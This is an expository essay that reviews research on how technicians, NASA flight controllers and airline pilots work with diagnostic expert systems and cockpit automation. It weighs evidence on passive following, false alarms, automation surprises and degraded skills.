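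Those who would leave the work with the person would not rely on this. A technician who sees "failed relay" on the screen may look for evidence that it is right and never enter a doubt, however easy the program makes it. They would have her trace the circuit and write down her own diagnosis first. She would then have a reason to question the machine's answer, but the work would take longer, and in routine cases she might make mistakes the machine would have avoided. The flight planning experiment tested this idea by having some pilots sketch their own routes. Planning first is not enough protection if people who have made their own plan still switch to a bad one from the computer. The same is true of partnership if people who can see and steer the machine still accept its bad answers.

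## Could technicians rescue a diagnosis by following the machine?

The expert system that Roth and colleagues studied in 1987 worked much like the imaginary consultant Woods had criticized two years earlier. The program directed the session and the technician supplied the data. Technicians could also think about the fault themselves, but this was secondary to supplying data.

In their 1994 summary of the results, Woods and colleagues called this arrangement "very brittle" when complications arose. The complications they list are novel situations, special local conditions, mistakes in carrying out instructions, and bugs in the program. In each case, somebody has to notice that the session has gone wrong and correct it.

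The summary describes how the arrangement failed but not how often, and it does not compare the results of passive and active technicians. It is therefore better evidence about the job the program left to its users than about which users did that job well.

### How a session can go off track

Another invented session with the overheated machine tool illustrates two of these complications. Suppose the pump is running normally but a coolant pipe is blocked. The coolant is hot and the tank is full, so the program prompts the technician for the motor current. She closes a clamp meter round the whole power cable and reads zero. But a clamp meter senses the magnetic field around a wire, and the fields of the wires inside a cable cancel out, so she would have read zero whether or not the pump was running. She needed to clamp a single wire, which the prompt did not mention. From the zero reading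 and an intact fuse, the program again diagnoses a faulty relay.

She can hear the pump running the whole time. If she is following the program passively, she doesn't act on the sound because no prompt covers it, and she replaces a good relay. If she has her own view of the problem, she realizes that a running motor must be drawing current. She measures the current again around one wire and enters the new value, and the program rules out the relay. But the program has no rule about pipes, so it stops without a diagnosis, and she has to trace the coolant from the pump until she finds where the flow stops.

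She corrected the bad reading while still using the program, but she had to take over from it to find the blocked pipe. Both steps depended on knowledge that using the program had never required.

Supplying good data can be hard even for experts. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) describes expert maintenance staff on computer-controlled manufacturing systems who had trouble collecting background information, testing hypotheses, attempting repairs and forming beliefs about causes. A program that takes over the reasoning still leaves its user to collect the information and often to attempt the repairs. But the finding also suggests that sessions with an expert system might go badly because the faults were hard to diagnose by any method. To show that the program made matters worse, researchers would need to see how similar technicians handled the same faults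 without it.

A technician who doubts the program also takes a risk. Woods had pointed out earlier that users could get into trouble for rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. Woods and colleagues add a third possibility, that the user rightly distrusts the program but cannot solve the problem herself. If the technician rejects the relay diagnosis and never finds the blocked pipe, she has ignored the company's expert and still has a broken machine. Even a capable technician therefore has a reason to keep following the program.

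### When step-by-step instructions work

In a 1971 study by Elliott and Joyce, high school students with 12 hours of training and a detailed step-by-step aid did at least as well as experienced Air Force technicians who used conventional methods. According to *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, a US Army review from the late 1980s, some concluded from this and similar studies that the armed forces could save time and money by relying on such aids instead of long training in troubleshooting. However, the experienced technicians did not use the aid, so the study does not show how well they would have done with it.

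The Navy had a much worse experience with step-by-step methods. In 1985, after an extensive review of fleet maintenance, Nauta concluded that the Navy's training, manuals and test equipment had left technicians unprepared for many of the faults they met. The Navy had expected built-in test equipment to isolate faults among electronic components, but it missed its targets. The manuals lacked the information technicians needed to find those faults themselves, and the Navy had deliberately left troubleshooting out of their training. Many technicians could only swap parts until the problem disappeared, or call in contractors and special teams. They also lacked the basic knowledge they needed to learn from experience.

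The Army review reconciles the two results. Step-by-step aids let novices perform well if the aids are available, are accurate and cover the fault. Military manuals often arrived late and full of errors, and then lagged behind changes to the equipment. Technicians tended to lose confidence in an inaccurate manual and stop using it. Novices may have been especially likely to do this, because they lacked the experience to fill in what the manual left out.

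The Navy evidence concerns manuals and test equipment rather than expert systems, and it comes from a fleet that had several problems at once. But a program that dictates every step leaves its user in a similar position when it has no more rules to apply. The Navy responded by calling for more theoretical training and developing "enriched" job aids, which would teach technicians about the equipment while they repaired it.

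### What it takes to follow instructions well

People follow instructions more accurately when they understand what the steps are for. E. E. Smith and L. Goodman reported in 1984 that people assembling an electrical circuit from written instructions made more errors if they received only a sequence of steps than if the instructions also related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. Woods and colleagues take this as evidence that following instructions is active work, because the reader has to fill gaps the writer left. More detailed wording can close some gaps, but instructions that cover every exception become harder to use in ordinary cases. In the invented session, explaining that the purpose was to find out whether the motor was running might have helped more than a page about clamp meters.

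Users who think for themselves can still fail. In studies of real and simulated accidents, nuclear plant operators using written procedures had two kinds of problems. Some kept following the rules after circumstances had changed. Others, who were active users by the usual definitions, correctly saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect.

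Even when the right instructions exist, users may have to work out that they apply. Woods and colleagues describe a type of nuclear incident that has a suitable written procedure, but its symptoms at first resemble those of another problem with its own procedures. Some of the best clues lie in the timing of events, and operators have to step outside the procedures to handle the incident. An expert system that prompts for one reading at a time, with no way to enter when each reading changed, would also miss these timing clues.

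People who seem to follow instructions passively may also be using a good deal of initiative. After the Three Mile Island accident, managers at one nuclear plant required staff to follow every written procedure exactly. Hirschhorn, who described the plant in 1993, found the procedures incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers could not do some jobs properly if they followed the procedures strictly, and always waiting for permission to deviate would have slowed work badly. They developed a covert system that one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Records of compliance at such a plant could make its workers look far more passive than they were. Records from an expert system could mislead in the same way if a technician typed in the expected answers while testing her own theory with a meter.

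### Were active technicians simply better technicians?

Suppose a study found that technicians who formed their own view diagnosed more faults than those who passively followed the machine. Forming their own view might have helped them, or they might already have been more skilled.

Skill is a likely explanation. According to research described in *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, novices tend to search physically close to the symptom, while experts search among the parts that affect it, wherever those parts are. Experts can do this because they have a better mental model of how the parts affect one another. Both groups may use rules of thumb that link a symptom to a likely fault. When the rules fail, experts can reason from causes, while novices soon have more to keep in mind than they can manage. A program built only from rules of thumb lacks this causal reasoning, so its user has to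 supply it when the rules fail, which is when novices are weakest.

Experienced troubleshooters also learn more from performance aids, because they can see the principles behind the steps. Experience could therefore make a technician more active and more accurate.

A simple comparison of active and passive technicians could be misleading. In an invented example, ten experienced technicians each find 80% of the faults they are given and ten new ones each find 40%, whether or not they take an active part. Eight of the experienced technicians take an active part, but only two of the new ones do. The active group finds 72% of its faults and the passive group finds 48%, a gap of 24 percentage points that comes entirely from experience.

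Researchers could also mislabel the technicians. Woods and colleagues review experiments in which knowing the outcome of a case biased people's judgments of the decisions that led to it. Telling people to ignore the outcome did not remove the bias. A researcher who knows that a technician replaced the wrong part may judge the technician passive from a transcript that would otherwise suggest careful work. Researchers can guard against this by classifying sessions without knowing how they ended. They can also apply the "neutral observer criterion" by comparing a person's actions with what similar practitioners do at the same point in the same problem.

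A fairer test would randomly assign technicians of similar experience to one of two programs with the same rules, so that differences in skill would tend to even out between the groups. One program would dictate each step, and the other would let technicians choose the tests and enter their own suspicions. Some of the faults would lie outside the rules. Even this test would measure the effect of giving technicians the chance to be active rather than the effect of being active, because some would not take the chance.

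More theory lessons would probably not be enough to make passive technicians good troubleshooters. In a 1985 research survey, Morris reported several studies in which theoretical information did not improve troubleshooting, though technicians often wanted more of it. Novices usually needed guidance to use theory in searching for faults. Useful methods included relating a diagram to the actual equipment, having students plan their search, and teaching them to analyze symptoms.

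### The Air Force adviser that could not teach

An Air Force project begun in April 1987 examined whether an expert system built to advise technicians could also help train them. The system, the Intelligent Maintainer's Associate, helped technicians repair a test station for the electronics of the F-111 strike aircraft. Jones, Bamford and colleagues (1989) reported in *Maintainer's Associate Training Instructional Environment* that the adviser was "inarticulate" and unsuitable for a teaching system. The expert part of a teaching system generally has to explain what it is doing and why, but a program can reach a diagnosis without being able to do so.

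The team replaced the adviser with a simulation in which students could choose any test point. A student who chose a useless test could find out for herself why it was useless. The new system could work with any equipment its developers could represent as an acyclic directed graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each part to the parts it affects and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

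Suppose a signal passes from a receiver through an amplifier to a display, and the display is blank. If the student finds a good signal at the amplifier's output, the receiver and the amplifier must both be working, and the fault lies further along. If she finds no signal, she has to test further back. The ban on loops excludes circuits in which a later part feeds back into an earlier one, unless the developers treat the whole loop as a single part.

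The choice of tests mattered because the military needed people who could search without instructions. Jones and colleagues accepted that modern equipment was too complex for people to maintain without automatic testing. But the military had relied heavily on automatic test equipment at the expense of trained staff, and when the equipment covered fewer faults than expected, there were too few skilled people to find the rest. Some built-in tests also produced so many false alarms that they created maintenance problems. Trained people were the "diagnostic resource of last resort". Nobody could train them on every system they might meet, so they most needed to know how to approach a fault.

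Designers of training software also debated who should be in control. In conventional computer-based training, the program controlled what students saw next, even when the sequence varied with their answers. Intelligent tutoring systems let students take control and pursue their own questions. The Air Force team moved in this direction by letting students freely choose test points.

The redesign is evidence that a program's ability to diagnose faults may be little use in teaching people to diagnose them. It does not show that students who used the simulation became better at rescuing a bad diagnosis. Jones and colleagues themselves observed that developers of intelligent tutoring systems had put little emphasis on evaluating results. Morris had similarly complained in 1985 that too many recent "experiments" in training technology generally were really demonstrations.

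Others wanted to change the aids that technicians used on the job. Swezey warned in 1987 that people usually find it demeaning when an aid leads them through a series of steps and leaves no room for their judgment. A year later, Yoon objected that a program that directs the session also makes it harder for the technician to think, because it stops her from following her own strategy and interrupts her reasoning with each prompt. Like Bainbridge, Yoon worried that users would get too little practice.

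Yoon proposed that the program should make suggestions, or that the technician and the program should each diagnose the fault separately. The program could then compensate for people's tendency to consider too few explanations and to overlook evidence against the one they favor. A program with a causal model of the equipment could also predict how a healthy machine would behave and compare that with the readings. In the case of the blocked pipe, it could predict that a running pump should keep the coolant moving, and so direct attention to the pipework without a specific rule about pipes, as long as the developers had included the pipes in the model.

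*The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding* favors this approach but still sees uses for automatic diagnosis. Novices may be unable to do the job without it, and so may tired technicians under time pressure. When a weapon has to be back in service as fast as possible, the review puts speed ahead of the technician's wish to control the session or learn from it.

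## Did flight controllers work with expert systems or around them?

Unlike the technicians in the 1987 study, flight controllers did not have to supply their program's readings, and they could often check the same data on another screen. Controllers who distrusted the program could work without it. Some controllers came to depend on the new software anyway. That counts in its favor, but it is less clear what they were depending on.

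### The Real Time Data System

In the mid-1980s, a mainframe computer in mission control sent numbers to monochrome screens, and controllers had to work out what the numbers meant. One screen for the shuttle's communications equipment showed 250 values. For some calculations, controllers read values off the screen and typed them into a separate personal computer.

NASA began the Real Time Data System in 1987 to bring more automation into this room. It wanted to fly more missions without hiring many more controllers. It also feared losing knowledge, because about half its workforce were Apollo veterans within five years of retirement. Like the Air Force, NASA hoped to turn its senior people's expertise into rules before they left. But the builders wanted to support controllers rather than replace them, and controllers helped develop the software. *Advanced Automation in Space Shuttle Mission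 Control* (Heindel, Rasmussen and McFarland, 1991) called this joint team a key ingredient of the project.

The first two expert systems monitored the shuttle's communications and its main engines. *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* (Muratore, Heindel and colleagues, 1989) reports that both were first used on STS-26, the first shuttle flight after the Challenger accident, in September 1988. The communications program had about 500 rules. Around 100 of them checked for signs of trouble, and the computer could run through these two or three times a second. The rest were used only when the first group found a problem. The display showed the 250 numbers on a color diagram of the equipment.

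Even a correct rule could give a wrong answer if it combined measurements from different times. The builders' example was a small thruster that steers the shuttle. If the thruster has a command to fire but the pressure in its chamber is low, it has failed off. If it has no command but the pressure is high, it has failed on. The shuttle sent down a full set of measurements every second, and a program that combined the command from one second with the pressure from the next could diagnose a failure in a thruster that had fired normally. The Real Time Data System prevented this by keeping each second's measurements together. Without this safeguard, a controller who saw only the words "failed on" could not have told whether the thruster was broken or the program had mixed data from different seconds.

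According to the builders, the system alerted controllers to a problem during a flight several times before they noticed it on the older displays. In several cases, NASA removed the mainframe displays and controllers relied entirely on the new ones. After an engine problem stopped the first attempt to launch STS-34, engineers could replay the data within minutes, whereas the old system took 30 minutes to five hours to retrieve it. Heindel and colleagues added that most of the prototypes were good enough to go into regular use.

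The builders did not count false alarms or missed faults. Their system also displayed data three or four seconds sooner than the mainframe, so some of the early warnings may have come from faster data rather than better reasoning. Some of the software that controllers adopted made no diagnoses. One program drew a moving picture of the shuttle's robot arm, whose position controllers had previously worked out from the angles of its joints. Another compared the winds at the landing site with the shuttle's limits, which the flight director used to do with a paper graph while the weather officer read out the figures. Controllers' reliance on such displays is weak evidence of what they would do with a diagnosis they disagreed with.

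The builders also expected the diagrams to shorten training. New controllers had spent much of their time learning to picture the equipment from columns of numbers. With the diagrams, they could start diagnosing faults sooner. If Bainbridge's argument applies here, a controller who has never built that picture from the numbers may be unable to do so when the diagram is wrong.

### What Malin and colleagues found in NASA's designs

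Malin and colleagues (1991) looked for design problems that made NASA's fault management programs less reliable or harder to use. Their case studies were programs that dealt with faults in aerospace systems in real time. The researchers also looked at how NASA's teams had developed these programs.

A recurring problem in the project's papers is that the program does not provide information the user needs. Schreckenghost and Malin (1993), in *User as intelligent agent*, argued that many apparent problems with the user interface were really of this kind. For instance, a controller might complain of a cluttered screen when the real trouble is that it lists the program's conclusions without the readings behind them. The designers would then have to make the program keep those readings and pass them on, because new colors and menus would not help.

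In *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) therefore advised designers to treat the user as part of the system. Designers would work out which activities the person and the program had to coordinate and what information had to pass between them, separately from deciding what the screens should look like.

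The researchers studied designs, many of them prototypes. They did not measure how well controllers found faults when they used a program and when they did not, or when they used a poor design and a better one. Their cases can show how a design might lead a controller to avoid the program, but not how often this happened.

### A false alarm on the shuttle's robot arm

A program called DESSY (Decision Support System) shows how this could happen. It monitored the pedestals and latches that hold the shuttle's robot arm, using data from the Real Time Data System. In *DESSY*, Land, Malin and Culp described a prototype they had demonstrated during two shuttle missions in 1992. Malin, who had led the 1991 study, helped build it.

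Motors stow the arm by rolling its pedestals into the payload bay, and two small switches turn on when the pedestals reach the stowed position. In the following sequence, the program's conclusions come from Land and colleagues' account, but the controller and her reactions are invented.

1. The arm is out. The shuttle is moving out of range of a relay satellite, the signal is breaking up, and one of the switches wrongly reads "on".
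2. DESSY labels the switch "questionable-on". A switch that was really stuck on would disable one of the two stowing motors, so the program also changes the status of the pedestals to "expect single-motor stow".
3. The controller sees a warning about the motors, although nothing has happened to them. If the screen gives only the conclusion, she cannot see that it depends on one reading from a failing signal. The score for signal quality may not help her, because it often dropped too late.
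4. She searches the raw data, finds the switch and decides that a real fault is unlikely. She has now done the diagnosis by hand, and has also had to trace the program's conclusion back to its source.
5. The signal recovers, the switch reads "off" and the program withdraws its conclusions. A message list now holds the warnings and the withdrawals in order of time. Anyone who reads it later has to match them up to discover that nothing is wrong, and a real failure in the same few minutes would be just another line.
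6. After several such episodes, she stops reading the list. When the crew next moves the arm, she follows the operation from the raw data alone.

Land and colleagues did not report that any controller gave up on DESSY in this way, but they allowed for the possibility. Users could gray out the program's conclusions and keep the raw data on the screen while the program kept running in the background. The designers had in effect built a workaround into the display. It let the controller dismiss all of the conclusions together, but Land and colleagues described no way for her to mark one reading as bad and have the program base its conclusions on the others.

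Much of the redesign aimed to prevent false conclusions. In normal operation, readings that should have changed together could change up to three seconds apart, and early versions of DESSY had wrongly treated this as sensor failure. The later version concluded that the pedestals had reached the stowed position if at least one switch was on, the pedestals had been moving toward that position, and the current command was to stow. One dead switch could no longer prevent the right conclusion, and a stray "on" reading could not by itself produce the wrong one when the arm was out and nobody had commanded a stow.

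Some bad data would always get through, so the team added rules that corrected the program's mistakes once reliable data returned. On STS-46, the signal disappeared for about seven minutes, starting seconds after the latches began to release the arm, and the release was over by the time it came back. DESSY worked out the latches' new position from the fresh data without a restart. Land and colleagues thought users would certainly have lost confidence if the screen had kept showing the wrong position.

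An earlier version of DESSY relied on controllers and crews to follow procedures. When somebody broke a flight rule during a training simulation, the program failed to monitor the operation. After that, the team allowed no rule in DESSY to depend on people following procedures.

These changes gave controllers fewer reasons to gray out the conclusions, but did less to show where a conclusion came from. The label "questionable-on" at least marked a conclusion as tentative. Controllers wanted to know that something had failed even if it had since recovered, so the builders planned a better record of past failures for a later version.

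Thronesbery and Malin (1998), in *Field Guide for Designing Human Interaction With Intelligent Systems*, gave a hypothetical example of how a design team might make more of the process visible. A controller objects that a proposed display shows how long a motor ran only after it has stopped, when he wants to watch the time while it runs. A specialist in human-computer interaction suggests adding the expected time, and the controller realizes that he needs two expected times, one for a single motor and one for a pair. With such a display, he could see for himself that a movement was taking longer than two motors should need, without waiting for a conclusion or looking for it in a list.

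The example also shows why the guide's method relied on repeated prototypes. Controllers had never used software like this and could not specify at the outset what they wanted, but they could say what was missing after trying a design on a realistic task.

A more ambitious redesign was for the thermal control system of the planned space station Freedom. In *Visualization of dynamic processes*, Potter, Woods and colleagues (1992) organized a display around what the equipment is meant to do. Such a display might trace heat from the cabin to the radiators and show the program's diagnosis at the point where the heat stops moving. The controller could then compare the diagnosis with the information around it. Potter and colleagues thought such displays could present information that would otherwise stay hidden inside the program. Like the other redesigns, this one proposed a way to bring the controller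 and the program together. Christoffersen and Woods later made visibility and ease of redirection general principles.

### An experiment in which the help sometimes failed

In a laboratory experiment, Lorenz and colleagues had people run a simulation of the system that controls a spacecraft's atmosphere. When a fault occurred, an expert system used a model of the equipment to give them one of three levels of help.

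| Level of automation | What the expert system did | What was left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provided a computerized guide to finding faults | Find the fault and carry out the recovery |
| Medium | Diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery | Judge the advice and carry out the recovery |
| High | Diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery | Approve or veto the recovery |

The help failed completely in a tenth of the trials, and operators had to manage without it. If watching is poor preparation for taking over, operators with the high level of help should have been the worst prepared, because they had the least to do.

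While the automation worked, it helped operators diagnose faults more accurately and identify them faster, and they rated their workload lower. When it failed, operators took longer to identify faults, but to the researchers' surprise the delay was greater at the medium level of automation than at the high one. Records of which information operators had looked at suggested that this was because those at the high level did not have to carry out repairs and had used some of the time to examine the fault. Operators at the medium level had also received a diagnosis, but then had to work through the recovery.

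This is evidence against the simple rule that less automation keeps people better prepared. How people use the time that automation frees also matters, and so does the display. Lorenz and colleagues expected the high level of automation to have this benefit only where the interface let operators gather information efficiently. Their result is compatible with Bainbridge's emphasis on practice, since the operators at the high level seem to have kept practicing diagnosis.

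But the experiment tested an easier kind of failure than the one the technician with the snapped wire faced. Operators can tell when help disappears altogether, but a confident wrong diagnosis doesn't alert them to the problem, and an operator at the high level might approve the wrong repair. Failures were also common in the experiment. People who lose help in one trial out of ten have good reason to keep studying the system, whereas a controller whose program has worked for months may spend her time on other things.

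### Life support that ran by itself

*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes software that controlled experimental life support equipment at the Johnson Space Center for months on end. Its developers wanted to free test engineers from routine monitoring so they could do other work, and the engineers did find other uses for their time. But the developers recognized that the engineers might then know less about what was happening and lose their skill at handling problems.

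The first system managed gases during a 1997 test in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one person. The software moved the gases between the crew, the plants, an incinerator for solid waste and several tanks. Previous tests had required people at the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new system usually took six to eight hours of people's time a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. A week with two incinerations and a harvest would have taken at most 23 hours.

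The second system recovered drinking water from wastewater, and its software ran for 98.75% of the time between spring 2001 and spring 2002, with four or five days of interruption. One engineer at a time supervised it, usually from an office, and checked on it three or four times a day. The engineers liked the remote monitoring software so much that they quickly requested more features than the team had the resources to build.

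People still had to intervene. Microbes clogged the water processor, and someone had to clear them out by hand. In the earlier test, some of the wheat died from a lack of nutrients, and the team had to plant more and adjust the nutrients manually. Sensors needed calibration, computers failed and networks went down.

For these occasions, the engineers could suspend part of the automation, either by stopping a single procedure or by preventing the software from sending commands to a whole subsystem. When somebody had to enter the plant chamber, for example, the engineers could block the injection of carbon dioxide. The software continued to monitor the equipment while people controlled it by hand, so it could still warn of danger and track their changes. The engineers could also change a target, such as the level of a gas, without taking the software offline.

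These are examples of steering, and they avoid many of the drawbacks of a full takeover. An engineer who suspended one procedure kept the rest of the automation and its warnings, whereas the controller who grayed out DESSY's conclusions lost all of them. The arrangement suited life support partly because many problems developed slowly enough for a person to come in from the office and deal with them.

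Schreckenghost and colleagues found that an engineer who checked the system a few times a day needed a summary of what had happened in between, including problems the software had diagnosed and what it had done about them, rather than just a list of raw readings. Their figures for hours of work and hours of operation are good evidence that the automation saved labor. But the researchers did not test how well engineers diagnosed an unfamiliar fault after months of occasional checks, so the study does not settle Bainbridge's worry that skills would fade.

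### Fault advisers for crews far from Earth

A message between Houston and a crew near Mars can take more than 20 minutes to arrive, so the crew would have to diagnose urgent problems with whatever help they had on board. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) to help both crews and flight controllers. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, in *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, reported three trials in an Earth-based mock-up of a deep space habitat.

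Mission control already had a rule-based program called CRANS, whose users wrote and maintained the rules. Keeping the rules up to date was difficult because the International Space Station changed constantly. ACAWS instead used a model of the equipment that specified which tests each fault would cause to fail, such as a check that a voltage was within its limits. The program then looked for faults that could explain which tests were currently passing and failing.

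Often more than one fault could explain the symptoms. ACAWS then labeled each candidate "possibly failed" and prompted the crew for an observation that no sensor could supply. It repeated this until one candidate remained or it ran out of tests to suggest. It also calculated what the crew would lose in the meantime. Suppose that either a power port or a converter has failed. Either failure would cut power to the oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors. A failed port would also cut power to a lamp, and a failed converter would cut power to a pump. The crew can't yet be sure about the lamp or the pump, but they know that both sensors are out and can act on that before they find the cause.

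Users could also enter an imaginary failure and see what it would affect. This is close to what Woods had wanted from an adviser in 1985. Trainees could test their understanding by predicting the effects of a failure and then checking their predictions against the model.

In the first trial, in September 2011, the habitat stood in the Arizona desert and communicated with Houston over a simulated delay. Three flight controllers evaluated ACAWS and gave very favorable opinions and workload ratings. The second trial, in June 2012, used the same set of planted power failures. One controller said the program had given the crew such useful direction that there was "little need for us to do anything other than concur". A crew member recalled being told which procedure to use, "which the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure".

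Colombano and colleagues took these comments as signs of less work and a more independent crew, but the comments may also describe people following the program passively. If the crew follows the program and the controllers agree because they are looking at the same program, their agreement adds little protection against a wrong diagnosis. Another participant said that the two groups had reached "common agreement with ACAWS". The researchers would have had to plant a failure that the program misdiagnosed to find out whether the two groups would have caught a mistake together.

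The last trial, in September 2012, put four people, including a serving astronaut, in the habitat for ten days. The planted failures cut power to sensors that the crew had to restore within ten minutes. This time ACAWS passed its diagnosis to a second program, which could handle the recovery in three ways. The crew could do every step by hand, confirm the plan and let the software carry it out, or hear about the recovery only after the software had finished. These options were much like Lorenz's levels of automation, so the trial could have checked that surprising result in a more realistic setting, but Colombano and colleagues gave no recovery times or error rates for the three arrangements.

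In later work at Ames, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues observed how people at NASA resolved unexpected problems, interviewed astronauts and system experts, and studied models of problem solving. They concluded that crews farther from Earth would need more access to data, training they could use when they needed it, and support for troubleshooting decisions. On this view, a program that supplies a diagnosis meets only part of the need, because the crew would also have to replace some of the data and knowledge that flight controllers now provide. McTigue and colleagues asked researchers in human-computer interaction how to design such tools, which remained an open question.

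*Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program* (Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a distant crew would have to replace. It examines how the station's staff handled warning signs that nobody had planned for. NASA published the report in June 2025, but the team delivered its findings in September 2017. The study followed a spacewalk in which an astronaut had trouble seeing and breathing, and investigators concluded that people had missed early signs of danger. The researchers interviewed 17 people, watched live operations (including four spacewalks), and analyzed documents and recorded meetings.

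They found that the program planned thoroughly for known problems, but that this led some staff to assume they had already identified every risk. When something unplanned happened, the station relied on experienced people who knew its systems well, and it risked losing them through retirement and rapid turnover. The study did not test crews working alone or any diagnostic program. But a model like the one in ACAWS contains only the faults and connections its developers thought to include, so a crew that trusted it completely could make the same mistake, with far fewer experts within reach to correct them.

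## Were cockpit failures human error, too much automation or poor coordination?

An airline crew, unlike a crew near Mars, can usually reach help by radio, but close to the ground it may have only seconds to use that help. By the mid-1990s, several airliners in working order had crashed after the automation did something the pilots did not expect.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argued that accidents in automated cockpits were breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation. They called for clearer displays, simpler modes and more practice. Many people in the industry instead blamed either the pilots, and wanted better training and stricter procedures, or the amount of automation, and wanted less of it. Woods and Sarter rejected both explanations.

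Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If careless or unskilled pilots are the problem, most pilots should do well with the same equipment. If automation itself is the problem, crews of highly automated aircraft should do worse even on ordinary flights. If coordination is the problem, most pilots should manage ordinary flights well, but many should have trouble at the same points, especially where the automation changes mode by itself and the change is easy to miss.

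### What pilots reported

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) highlights two survey results from the study. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand.

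Sarter and Woods sent 887 questionnaires to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, with the same two statements and a request to describe actual incidents. They received 135 replies. About two thirds of these pilots said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes they did not understand. Of the pilots who had never flown another computerized cockpit, 54% reported such modes, compared with 11% of the 19 who had. Experience seems to help, which fits the training explanation. However, pilots with incidents to report may have been more likely to reply, and the response rate was only 15%.

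Data entry accounted for 54 reports, many of them because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at once. Another 38 concerned the way the computer calculated a climb or descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a pilot selected a steep climb at a fixed vertical speed and the airspeed then strayed too far from its target, the automation switched modes to protect the airspeed, which could change the rate of climb dramatically.

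Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated part of Wiener's survey a decade later at another airline and received 562 usable replies from 2,909 questionnaires. These pilots had more than twice as much experience in automated aircraft as Wiener's and were slightly more positive about automation, but on average they still agreed that it surprised them. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises, but a single survey cannot show whether experience had reduced the surprises or whether pilots uneasy with automation had moved to other aircraft.

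Hutchins and colleagues also found a pattern of answers that combined reports of surprises and misunderstood modes with a belief that automation helped the pilot stay ahead of the aircraft. They connected this pattern with interviews in which pilots sometimes called the automation "magic". A pilot who thinks this way may be content with automation that she could not correct.

### How a surprise develops

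Woods and Sarter identified three conditions that make automation surprises most likely: the automation acts without a new command, the pilot does not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. One incident in the 737 survey shows how these conditions can combine.

1. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and had entered that altitude in the flight management computer. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead. They did so, but left the old altitude in the computer.
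2. The display showed the point at which the descent should begin. The autopilot, the automatic throttles and the vertical navigation mode were all on, so the pilots expected the aircraft to start down by itself.
3. The aircraft passed the point and stayed level, while its airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots had to work out why.
4. They found the cause and started the descent. The computer, now well above its planned path, commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it. The airspeed rose to the maximum limit, and the descent caused an air traffic control alert.

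This incident fits all three diagnoses. The crew forgot an entry, the automation controlled both height and speed, and the display showed a descent point without showing that the descent would not happen. The forgotten entry was hard to catch because nothing went wrong when the crew made the mistake, and the first clear warning came from the aircraft's behavior. Even after finding the cause, the crew did not get the gentle descent they presumably wanted.

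According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover that they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something odd, rather than from the displays that show the automation's mode. A crew has time to recover at 29,000 feet, but near the ground it may discover the misunderstanding too late.

The mode display on these aircraft is mainly a set of short labels above or beside the main flight instruments. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, who counted about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height on a typical airliner. A green box appears briefly around a label when it changes, but the researchers found that 30–40% of the changes went undetected. A miss rate that high is hard to attribute to a few inattentive pilots, and Boeing, as a manufacturer, had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

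### Sixteen pilots out of twenty

The surveys relied on pilots recognizing what they did not understand. In a second study, Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and the other six were finishing their conversion to it. Each flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced tasks based on the earlier reports and asked questions in quiet moments.

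Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Just before takeoff, each pilot also had to explain how to stop the aircraft if something went wrong at 40 knots. Most said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. But below 64 knots, the automatic throttles would push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected them. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting them. One of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

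The pilots also had to explain how to get out of the automatic approach mode, which they must do at once if a controller tells them to turn away from traffic while landing. Only three knew all three ways, three others knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven gave one method that worked and one that did not. Later in the flight, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed. The main sign was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at the display.

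Poor coordination fits these results better than human error or too much automation. The pilots handled ordinary tasks well, and when they failed, most failed in the same places. Experience made a large difference on only three tasks, which did not include the aborted takeoff. Some pilots said afterward that they had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. A crew can fly for years without having to stop a takeoff at 40 knots, so they have no occasion to discover that they don't know how.

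But the researchers were looking for gaps in pilots' understanding and chose situations that earlier pilots had found troublesome, so the failure rates do not apply to an average flight. The pilots described the aborted takeoff instead of carrying it out, and some argued that they would have held the throttles back by hand. An observer scored their answers during the flight, and there was no video for anyone else to check. The study is strong evidence that many trained pilots misunderstood parts of the automation, but weaker evidence of what they would have done in an emergency.

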